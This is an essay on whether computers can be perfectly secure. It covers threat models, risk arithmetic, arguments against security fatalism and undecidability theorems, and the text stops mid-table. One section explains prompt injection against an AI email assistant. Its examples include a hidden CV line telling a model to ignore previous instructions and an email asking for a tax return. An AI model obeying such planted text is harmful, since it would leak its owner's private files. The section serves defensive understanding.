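# Can a computer be perfectly secure? What "nothing is secure" does and does not justify

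## What it means to call a computer secure

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers and the information on them from people who would read it, change it or block access to it without the right to do so. Early work dealt with large machines shared by many people. The same problems now occur on any laptop that exchanges data with unknown computers over the internet.

Whether a computer can be perfectly secure is an old question in the field. The usual answer is no, but people disagree about what follows from that, partly because they use "secure" for two claims of very different strength. Distinguishing these claims requires some vocabulary, most of which can be explained with one example: a home computer that holds its owner's tax returns, medical letters and photographs, receives email from anyone who knows the address, and runs an AI assistant that reads the mail and drafts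 replies.

### Rules, attackers and flaws

Nobody can call a computer secure or insecure until someone has decided what should and should not happen on it, a decision known as the security policy. Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, sorts the policy's rules into three kinds. Confidentiality rules determine who may learn what, integrity rules determine which changes people and programs may make, and availability rules determine when the system must accept input and produce results. On a home computer that holds tax returns, for example, only the owner may read or change the returns, and they must open when the owner needs them.

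A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what needs protecting. Schneider advises builders to settle it before they design any defence, because otherwise they risk building a system that resists the wrong adversary. Schneider's chapter includes a ranking of attackers, based on work by a US Defense Science Board task force, that runs from people who blunder into trouble, through disgruntled employees and criminals after money, up to states intent on overthrowing a government. A home user has good reason to plan for the criminals. Planning for a foreign intelligence service would cost more than most households could pay, so a home user can reasonably leave it out.

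Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break the system's security rules. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. For example, the Internet worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached more than 1,000 computers by the end of the day after its release. *Of worms, viruses and Core War*, A. K. Dewdney's *Scientific American* column of March 1989, describes one of its routes, a small service called fingerd that gave out information about a machine's users. The vulnerability was that fingerd had a fixed amount of memory for each request but didn't check the request's length. The worm's exploit was a request too long to fit. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory that held the instructions for fingerd's next step, which let the worm run its own commands.

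A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so even an owner who installs every update is exposed to it. Schneider expects any non-trivial system to have vulnerabilities, but still thinks such a system can be secure. Some flaws have no known exploit, and others take more skill or money to exploit than the attackers in the threat model have. He warns that ignoring these flaws is risky, because one that nobody can exploit now may become exploitable later.

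A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send data to it or take data from it. A home computer's attack surface includes its inbox, browser, wireless connection and USB ports. In *Musings*, an editorial for the magazine *;login:*, Rik Farrow (2014) blamed input for most security problems. In his view, a computer could run any operating system and be safe if nobody could send it anything, but it would then have almost no use.

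Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Schneider's example is a spelling checker, which needs to read only the document and the dictionary. An attacker who takes over the checker gets whatever access it has, so limiting it to those files keeps the attacker from reading the rest of the disk.

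Risk is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer's owner has a 2% chance each year of losing every file to an attacker and would put the loss at $5,000. The risk is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100 a year. Keeping a backup disk in a drawer doesn't change the probability but cuts the loss to perhaps $500, so the risk falls to $10 a year. That $10 is the residual risk, which is what remains after protections are in place. Spending another $200 a year to remove it would not be worthwhile. These figures need some care, because a likely minor loss and an unlikely ruinous one can have the same calculated risk, and in practice the owner has to estimate the probability.

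### Two claims under one word

Someone who calls the home computer secure may be making either of these claims:

- **Absolute security:** no attacker, by any means, at any time, can make the system break its rules.
- **Relative security:** a stated rule holds against a stated attacker under stated assumptions.

The absolute and relative claims differ in what they quantify over. Write H(a, m, t) for "the rules hold when attacker a uses means m at time t". The absolute claim is that H(a, m, t) is true for every a, m and t, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The relative claim is that H is true for every attacker in a list A and every method in a list M, as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that the processor works as its manual describes and that the owner has not told anyone the password. The absolute claim implies every relative claim about the same rules, but a relative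 claim does not imply the absolute one unless its lists contain everything. A thief who succeeds with a method outside M refutes the absolute claim but not the relative one.

Whether a password is adequate depends on the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a password of four letters, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. They allowed that this might be considered adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal. At five seconds a guess, trying every value would take about 26 days without a break. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in under half a second.

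A post on the security blog System Overlord gives a similar example, in which a company's payroll system uses random four-digit PINs. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so an attacker with unlimited attempts needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the system locks an account after ten wrong guesses, the chance of getting into a given account drops to 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. One employee might accept that risk. The same lockout protects the employer poorly, because an attacker with a list of 1,000 usernames may not care whose account opens, and the chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63% (the post gives 64%).

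The absolute claim is also much harder to support with evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement" because, to prove success, a designer has to show that the design anticipates every possible threat. Bill Young, in *Why Security is Hard*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, says the hardest part is convincing yourself that you have thought of every attack before the attacker does. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a post on Schneier on Security, that experts can show an encryption method is insecure by breaking it. If they can't break it, they can report that many clever people have spent a long time trying, but somebody cleverer may still succeed.

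Relative claims are easier to support, but Schneider's chapter points out that tests and analyses usually cover particular attacks, while the owner wants to know whether the computer is secure against particular attackers. Nobody knows how to list every attack that a given attacker might devise.

### The machine in concrete

A well-known expression of the idea that nothing is secure began as a joke by Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had written a 40-page analysis of the 1988 worm within weeks of the event. The only truly secure system, he said, is one "powered off, cast in a block of concrete" and shut in a lead-lined room under armed guard, "and even then I have my doubts". Dewdney printed the line at the head of the March 1989 column and took it as a sign that Spafford was still worried, even though programmers had already fixed most of the features that let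 the worm spread. Young's lecture quotes a similar joke from Robert H. Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, whose three golden rules forbid owning a computer, switching it on or using it.

Even a computer encased in concrete is not secure, because it fails on availability. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorized denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, along with unauthorized release and modification of information, and one of their examples was firing a bullet into a computer. Schneider points out that any confidentiality rule is easy to satisfy if the availability rules are weak enough, since attackers can learn nothing from a system that does nothing. The computer in concrete could be called secure under a policy with no availability rule, but so could any object that does nothing.

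Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with denial of use against the wishes of whoever controls the information. In the joke, that person presumably ordered the concrete, so the loss of use may not count as a security failure under their definition. Spafford has since argued that it doesn't matter who makes a system unavailable. His CERIAS post of November 2026, *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, discussed an outage of Microsoft 365, a suite of online office services, that affected hospitals and governments in several countries. Microsoft saw no sign of an attack. Spafford wrote that organisations unable to work properly still had a security problem, and that availability had been part of the definition of security for half a century.

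In *Answering the wrong questions is no answer*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Spafford (2009) called it "a nonsensical question" to ask how to make a system secure against all threats. Computers that control a communications satellite, serve a bank or sit in a school laboratory face different dangers, so a single answer for all of them would be worthless. He agreed that no real system has perfect security, because hardware fails, people make mistakes, and some attacks fall outside anything the designers expected. An attacker with enough motive, money and time can defeat any system, even if only by an extreme method such as denying service with nuclear weapons. The practical goal is to reduce the risk from likely threats to an acceptable level, usually by making an attack cost far more than the attacker expects to gain.

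The claim that a computer is perfectly secure has content, since one successful attack would refute it, so "nonsensical" is a little too strong if it means the claim is meaningless. But asking whether a computer is perfectly secure doesn't help the person building it, because the question doesn't specify which attacker to plan against or when to stop adding defenses.

### An assistant that reads the mail

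The AI assistant on the home computer is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions to take with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), describes agents as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. In its Federal Register notice (2026), CAISI separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login checks or memory handling, from new risks that arise from the language model.

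Prompt injection is one of the new risks. An attacker hides text in material that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. On the home computer, an email might contain hidden text telling the assistant to reply with last year's tax return. The sender doesn't need a password or a flaw in the operating system, because the assistant already has access to the files and mail, and anyone with the owner's email address can send text for it to read.

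The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in a single text. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software combines the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the emails, with markers labelling the role of each part. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results a tool returns, such as emails, enter the same stream of tokens as the developer's instructions and the role markers, so a malicious result can imitate them. The model then predicts the next token from the whole stream. David C argues that nothing in this process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

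Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the surname, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers train models to prioritise the developer's and the user's instructions over anything in outside text, and they mark that text as data. Both measures make a planted instruction less likely to work, but neither makes it impossible.

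Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers, the labels that tell a model whether text comes from a user, a tool or another source, affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and marked them as tool output. If the markers alone determined the model's internal activity, the classifier would have reported tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" at most 20%. So the models seem to represent text that sounds like a user's request much as they represent text marked as one, even when the marker is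 wrong. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

David C doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. The article therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk. It recommends a form of least privilege, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the tax returns, however well the stranger imitated the owner. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

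## What follows from "nothing is secure", and what does not

People who agree that no computer is absolutely secure can still disagree about what to do next. Some look for cheap ways to reduce the risk, some decide that defence is wasted effort, and some would keep the system off the network or never build it. None of these conclusions follows from "nothing is secure" without a further premise.

### Three conclusions and their missing premises

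Each of these arguments assumes that no computer is absolutely secure, then adds a premise of its own:

1. Some available measure lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. So take that measure.
2. No available measure lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. So stop trying, and don't blame anyone whose defences fail.
3. Even with the best available measures, the remaining loss is intolerable. So do not connect the system, or do not deploy it at all.

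Reducing the risk makes sense if at least one protective measure would lower the expected yearly loss by more than the measure costs per year. Giving up makes sense if no measure would. "Nothing is secure" implies at most that some expected loss remains whatever measure is in place. That is compatible with either case, so it gives no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

In the earlier example of a home computer, the owner faced an expected loss of $100 a year, and a backup disk cut it to $10. If the disk costs $20 a year, using it saves the owner $70 a year. Giving up on security would make sense only if the disk cost at least $90 a year and every other precaution also cost at least as much as it saved. Going offline would make sense only if the connection were worth less than $30 a year, which is the price of the disk plus the remaining loss. This assumes that a disconnected computer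 never loses a file.

### The slogan about one flaw

Security fatalism, also called security nihilism, is the view that because no defence is perfect, further defence is pointless or its failure is excusable. A 2016 post on the blog Noncombatant describes this view as widespread among technologists, many of whom would rather spend the money on features and speed, though this is one engineer's impression. The post also gives an example of a defence that works. C. A. R. Hoare, an early designer of programming languages, insisted that every time a program accessed a list of data, it check that the position was inside the list. Years later, his team offered customers a way to switch off the checks to make their programs faster. All of them refused because they knew how often the checks caught mistakes.

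A check of this kind would have stopped the overlong request that the 1988 worm sent to fingerd. Yet in 2016, according to Noncombatant, programmers were still writing new software in languages known to be unsafe. The post attributes this more to economics, politics and relations between people than to technical difficulty.

Fatalists often cite the slogan that attackers need only one vulnerability, while defenders need to be perfect. In the 2018 post *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor traces how this slogan leads to despair. If a single flaw makes a system insecure, and every large system has at least one flaw, then no large system is secure, and any work that leaves a flaw in place has achieved nothing.

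Gaynor argues that a single flaw does not determine how secure a system is, and lists four defenses that help without removing any flaws. Sandboxing confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over needs another flaw to get any further. Hashing stores passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, which makes a stolen password file less useful. Exploit mitigations make a flaw harder, and sometimes impossible, to use. Monitoring lets the defender notice a break-in and end it early.

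Monitoring even reverses the slogan, because the attacker now has to go unnoticed at every step. Suppose a theft takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. Even if every step succeeds technically, the attacker has only a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of finishing unnoticed.

Gaynor considers defenders to be winning as long as finding and exploiting flaws undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth. This is a relative claim, so it is only as good as the threat model behind it. Gaynor warns that a defender who plans for amateurs but is attacked by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, may have carefully calculated that a weak system is adequate. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their mitigations are to get around, so Gaynor wants testers to attack the system and measure the difficulty.

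The test also has to be much stricter for software that millions of people use. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular phone can use it on thousands of owners, so the exploit has to cost more than all those victims together are worth to the attacker.

### Pegasus and the excuse of imperfection

In July 2021 a group of newspapers reported on Pegasus, phone spyware that the company NSO Group sold to governments. They had a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, allegedly those of targets, including journalists and opposition politicians. Amnesty International's investigators found that Pegasus could infect a fully updated iPhone 12. In the most worrying attacks, the attacker sent data to a phone number through Apple's iMessage service, and the owner didn't have to tap anything.

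Some security experts responded to the Pegasus attacks by saying that there is no such thing as perfect security. The cryptographer Matthew Green answered them in "A case against security nihilism", a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. Green concedes that they are right at the extreme, because deploying Pegasus costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and nobody can stop every attacker with that kind of money. But it doesn't follow that Apple had done all it could. For that to be true, it must also be true that no reasonable measure would have stopped these attacks or made them much harder, and Green thinks that is false.

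The technical reason is that iMessage accepted many complicated kinds of data from strangers and processed them with code written in memory-unsafe languages, in which programmers must check for themselves that data fits the memory set aside for it. Green thought Apple could probably block attacks that need no action from the phone's owner, even if other attacks remained possible. The work would include rewriting most of iMessage in a safer language, using protections built into newer processors, and monitoring phones more closely for odd behaviour. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a change that crashed even 0.001% of a billion devices a day would crash 10,000 of them.

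Green wants to make mass attacks uneconomical. NSO could sell to many governments because it ran little risk of losing an exploit and could replace a lost one cheaply enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a working exploit costs $1 million. If it is used on 50,000 phones before anyone catches it, it costs $20 per phone. If better monitoring exposes it after 50 phones, it costs $20,000 per phone, and a government has to be more selective about which journalists it targets. Green accepts that a few rich governments would still break into phones, but he would prefer that to a world where any authoritarian government can buy the service.

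The post doesn't estimate what the repairs would cost Apple or how much they would raise NSO's costs, so its case for them is plausible but unproven. Its argument about blame is stronger. Only Apple can repair Apple's software, and Green expects Apple to do the expensive part only if customers hold it responsible. People who say only that perfect security is impossible reduce that pressure.

### When a defence costs more than it saves

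It is sometimes right to give up on a particular security measure. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the advice takes more of their time than the attacks do. He considers an attack that hits 1% of users each year, with each victim losing ten hours. That averages a tenth of an hour per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

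Much real advice fails this test badly. Herley estimates that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fake sites that collect passwords), their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. Rules about strong passwords don't protect someone whose computer already has a program that records every keystroke.

The figures date from 2009 and count only ordinary users' time and losses. Current losses are an upper limit on what people could gain by taking more care, but people might lose more than that if they dropped the precautions they already take. Fatalism would also require every security measure to be more trouble than it is worth, and Herley's own paper contains a counterexample. If a website locks an account after several wrong guesses, a simple six-digit PIN can be enough. The lockout barely inconveniences users and makes most of the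 advice about long passwords unnecessary.

### Why any measure can be called necessary

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical explanation for why bad security advice is hard to get rid of. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. To refute this, a critic would have to show that some shorter password is secure, meaning that no attacker will ever guess it, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but the expert can always reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

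In Herley's notation, Y is the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes and X is the set of systems that use some measure. Calling the measure necessary means that Y lies entirely inside X. Refuting that claim would require observing a system that is in Y but outside X, and no observation can show that a system is in Y. The same proof applies to any measure, whether it is eight-character passwords or something that does nothing for security.

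The opposite kind of claim, that a measure is sufficient for security, can be disproved by one successful attack on a system that uses it. People who have good evidence that a measure is sufficient against some attack often go on to call it necessary. In slides for a talk on the subject, Herley identifies this as the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Defending against attack X makes you safe from X, but it doesn't follow that you will succumb to X without that defense, because the attacker may never try X or may have an easier way in.

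New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of "necessary" ones, but no evidence can remove any, so the list tends to grow. Herley gives the example of two common rules, that passwords should be random and that nobody should use the same one twice. A person with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each has 4,000 bits to remember, plus about 525 more to recall which password goes with which account. Memorising 4,525 bits is like memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Each rule is sufficient to stop some attack, but if both are necessary, nobody who relies on memory can be secure.

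Even the weaker claim that a measure "improves security" can't be tested unless someone says what would count against it. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same until a ship sinks, so finding no difference in an ordinary year doesn't show that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. To test the rule against reusing passwords, a researcher could take people whose password had leaked from one site and count how many then lost an account elsewhere. If those who reused passwords lost no more accounts than those who didn't, the rule would have failed the test.

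In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to making falsification the standard. They argue that philosophers of science have largely moved on from it and now pay more attention to how researchers design reliable observations and use interventions and statistics to find causes. Their objection is a fair warning against dismissing everything unfalsifiable as unscientific, but it applies less to Herley, who expressly declines to rule on what counts as science and is worried about waste. The two positions also support similar work, since comparisons of outcomes with and without a security measure provide the sort of evidence that Spring and colleagues want.

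"Nothing is secure" is itself a claim of this kind. A computer could run for twenty years without a break-in and that wouldn't refute it, because an attack could still come tomorrow. So a person who agrees with it commits to very little about what will happen to any particular computer.

### The case against weighing risks

Some people who reject fatalism also object to weighing costs and benefits. Donn Parker's *Risks of Risk-Based Security*, a March 2007 column in Communications of the ACM, blames the poor state of security on this practice. Managers deal with risks every day, so when a security department describes a vulnerability as one more risk, Parker argues, they find it too easy to live with it in exchange for something they want more.

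Parker accepts the arithmetic for frequent losses such as virus infections, where a company can use its own experience, but not for rare attacks by fraudsters, spies and saboteurs. The likelihood and size of those attacks depend on people whose skills, aims and knowledge the defender can't know. Victims also keep their losses confidential, so there is little data. A small lapse can also have enormous consequences. Parker's example is Barings, a London bank that failed because a single branch, in Singapore, let one person hold duties that should have been separated.

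Parker proposes diligence in place of risk calculations. An organisation should do better than others in similar circumstances, exceed what laws and standards require, and use controls already known to be good, along with stronger new ones. A manager can check whether the organisation has done these things, whereas no one can check an estimate of next year's espionage losses.

The criticism of risk estimates is serious. The $100 a year in the home-computer example is exact only because it was invented, and a manager who wants to accept a vulnerability can usually find a probability low enough to justify it. But diligence doesn't remove the guesswork. Herley points out that people who choose measures on untestable grounds still make subjective judgments of plausibility. Diligence would also preserve the long password rules, since those were "well-known good" controls for decades. And an organization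 with better security than its peers may still have poor security if theirs is bad.

Others attribute the problem to how managers think about risk. TaoSecurity's *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (2006), a response to an earlier version of Parker's argument, suggests that managers accept security risks because they cannot picture what an incident would do. In *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, Schneier (2008) wants people to weigh the tradeoff deliberately instead of trusting their gut, and to consider buying insurance as one option. If either is right, managers need a better account of the consequences more than a new method.

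Dan Geer (2003), in *Comments on the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, gives a reason why managers might accept too much risk even when they understand it. Geer, then chief technology officer of the security firm @stake, was responding to a draft US government strategy. He argues that tradeoffs are inevitable because "provable security is never affordable while affordable security is never provable", and he would mostly leave them to the market. But markets fail when a risk is spread over many people and its effects come later, since whoever makes the tradeoff may not be the one who suffers from it.

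Geer offers no cost figures to support the double "never" in his dictum, and the price of proofs can change. His point about who pays doesn't depend on the dictum. A software company that leaves a flaw in place saves the cost of the repair, while its customers bear most of the damage. So the company can be better off doing nothing even when L − Lₘ is far greater than cₘ for everyone taken together. Geer's remedy is to make companies liable for the harm their insecure products cause, and network operators liable for attacks that come from their networks.

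Geer and Parker both want to stop managers from dismissing danger, but they disagree about measurement. Geer asks for more shared data and better numbers. He also warns that following correct procedure without a concrete goal makes risks worse, because it diverts money from real repairs and reassures people who don't know better. The same objection applies to Parker's diligence unless somebody checks whether the controls reduce losses.

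### Attackers who move to the next weak point

Parker also observes that enemies who cannot exploit one vulnerability often turn to another. If so, the simple comparison of L and Lₘ overstates the value of any measure that blocks a single route. A lock that prevents $90 of theft through the front door is worth only $30 if thieves then take $60 through a window. The calculation has to include the losses that move elsewhere.

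Payment cards with chips are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. Fumiko Hayashi, in a May 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, notes that when many countries adopted chips in the 2000s, criminals shifted to remote purchases, which don't require presenting the card, and the rate of remote fraud rose significantly. Australia and France later brought that rate down with stronger checks on customers' identity and automatic monitoring of transactions.

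Remote fraud did not surge in this way in the United States, which began the change in 2015. On debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it had already risen from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 of remote spending between 2013 and 2015, and it rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. One explanation is that American companies already had fairly good tools against remote fraud. Another is that criminals had little reason to switch to remote fraud, because American cards kept their magnetic stripes and these networks didn't require a PIN. Hayashi's February 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed shows that in-person fraud with counterfeit cards on those networks did not fall, at 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021.

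Research on ordinary crime gives some idea of how often offenders move elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Where researchers had looked for crime moving elsewhere, they found it in 26% of cases, according to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. In 27%, the benefit spread beyond the project's target. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

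These percentages may not apply to computers, because a burglar has to find another house, while a program can try a thousand other machines in a few minutes. Still, Herley notes that attackers can seldom adapt without extra effort or expense, since they may need a new exploit or new skills. When attackers switch targets or methods, many measures help less than they first appear to. This would justify fatalism only if it cancelled the whole gain every time, and the card figures from Australia and France suggest that defenders can reduce losses on the new route too.

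### Going offline, and the comparison with perfection

For some systems, refusing to connect is the right answer. The remaining loss may outweigh the benefits of connecting, or it may be impossible to repair. A bank can refund stolen money, but no one can make a published medical history secret again. Parker's doubts about measurement strengthen the case for refusal. If nobody can estimate the chance of a rare attack, an average loss per year means little, and a cautious owner may prefer not to connect.

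But the owner needs to show that the loss is intolerable for this system and this information. Saying that "nothing is secure" doesn't show this, because it is just as true of the alternatives. Filing cabinets have weak locks and paper burns, so if imperfect security were enough to rule out a computer, it would also rule out a filing cabinet.

The economist Harold Demsetz described the same mistake in a 1969 essay on public policy, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. He used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one and condemning the existing one for any shortfall. He preferred to compare arrangements that could exist. An ideal can still serve as a standard for that comparison, as long as people measure every option against it and choose the one that comes closest.

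Fatalists make the nirvana mistake when they compare an updated phone with an unbreakable one and decide that updating is useless, when the real alternative is a phone without the update. Demsetz thought that people who reason this way are especially prone to three fallacies, "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". All three are easy to find in computer security. People commit the first when they assume that a filing room is safe because hackers can't reach it, the second when they treat a password rule as free because nobody budgets for the users' time, and the third when they write rules that only someone able to memorise 1,362 digits of π could follow.

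Aiming for perfect security can also do harm. In *Tool Without A Handle*, a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Chuck Cosson argues that an unattainable goal can discourage people and draw effort away from basic precautions towards advanced products. He also claims that occasional small failures are better than none because they keep an organisation alert. This second claim is speculative, since the post has no data on whether organisations with more small failures have fewer large ones.

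Suppose a newspaper has to decide where to keep the names of its confidential sources, and exposure could get one of them killed. The editor might well refuse to put the list on any networked computer, however good its defences. But a burglar, a dishonest employee or the police might open a safe, so the editor still has to work out whether that is more likely than a foreign government breaking into a server.

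## Theorems that rule out a perfect security checker

Nobody can build a tool that would make the editor's decision easier by reading the code of every program and always reporting correctly whether it would ever leak a file. The reason goes back to a proof that the mathematician Alan Turing completed in 1936, which later researchers adapted to viruses, access rights and AI agents. Their theorems are the most rigorous support for the idea that nothing is secure. But the theorems are about checkers, and a system can be secure even if no checker is right about every system.

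### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from 10 stops at zero, while one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. The halting problem is to write a tester that takes any program's code and an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input.

Turing proved that no such tester exists. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called D. A programmer could use D to build another program, G, which takes a program's code as its input and does the following:

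1. Run D to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
2. If D's answer is "stops", loop forever. If D's answer is "runs forever", stop.

When G is given its own code, it loops forever if D's answer is that G stops, and it stops if D's answer is that G runs forever. D is wrong about G either way. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every possible tester.

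Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. Individual cases may still be easy, as the countdown is. In the halting problem, anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting cannot confirm that a program will run forever, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

### A virus that contains its own detector

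In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) applied the same reasoning to virus detection. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose D is now a detector that reads a program's code and reports whether the program is a virus. An attacker writes a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing harmful. If D reports no virus, the program infects other files.

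So if D reports a virus, the program infects nothing and D has raised a false alarm. If D reports no virus, the program spreads and D has missed it.

This program is a counterexample only to D. Once defenders have seen it, they can build a better detector, D₂, that first checks a list containing the correct answer for this program. The attacker then has to write a new program with D₂ inside. Every detector fails on some program, but not all on the same one. Cohen gave a simpler illustration, a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A computer can easily refuse to run any file that starts with that line, but the attacker can evade the check by changing the line to 123456.

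Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't avoid the problem. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen was willing to accept false alarms and some missed viruses if the detector still caught many viruses.

### Access rights that may leak

Eight years earlier, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had found a similar limit for permissions. Their 1976 paper, *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands can add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects or objects, if certain rights are already in the table. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already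 contain it.

Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, but nobody has the right to read it, and the only command that grants this right can be used only by someone who already has it. No sequence of commands can therefore leak the right to read.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and state, and each step of the machine becomes a command. One right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict leaks would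 solve the halting problem.

Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. The table below combines the 1976 results with later ones listed in UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline*, notes for a computer security class.

| Restriction on commands | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No deleting or destroying, at most two conditions per command | No |
| No destroying, at most one condition per command | Yes |
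| One basic operation per command | Yes |
| No creating subjects or objects | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |

Real systems seldom fit the easy cases. Even creating a file in Unix takes two basic operations, one to create the file and one to record its owner. Sandhu (1992) wrote in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases. But in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook.

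Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was that the proof for commands with a single operation wrongly assumed that deletions could never help cause a leak. Under the paper's definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired that proof, and the main theorem still holds.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems. They thought these people had surely already realised that they would have to work on individual systems or restricted classes of systems.

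### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result, known as Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a question is about what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

A simple search can tell whether a program's code contains the word "delete", because that depends only on the text. Whether the program ever outputs its owner's tax number depends on its behaviour, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. To see why, take any program P and build a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then, if P stops, prints the tax number. An algorithm that could always predict whether the new program prints the number could also predict whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

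Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that most important security problems are impossible to solve for general-purpose computers, but adds that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". People can redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

### A gatekeeper for programs written by AI

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that write code. An AI assistant submits small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has the exact rules and unlimited time, but must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, if a program breaks a rule at step 500, the number 500 is a sufficient certificate, because anyone can run the program to that step and check.

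Pérez-Acle considers three rules. Safety means the program never performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Confidentiality means it publishes the same values in the same order, though possibly at different times, whichever of two secrets it receives. Response means it eventually answers every request.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
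|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

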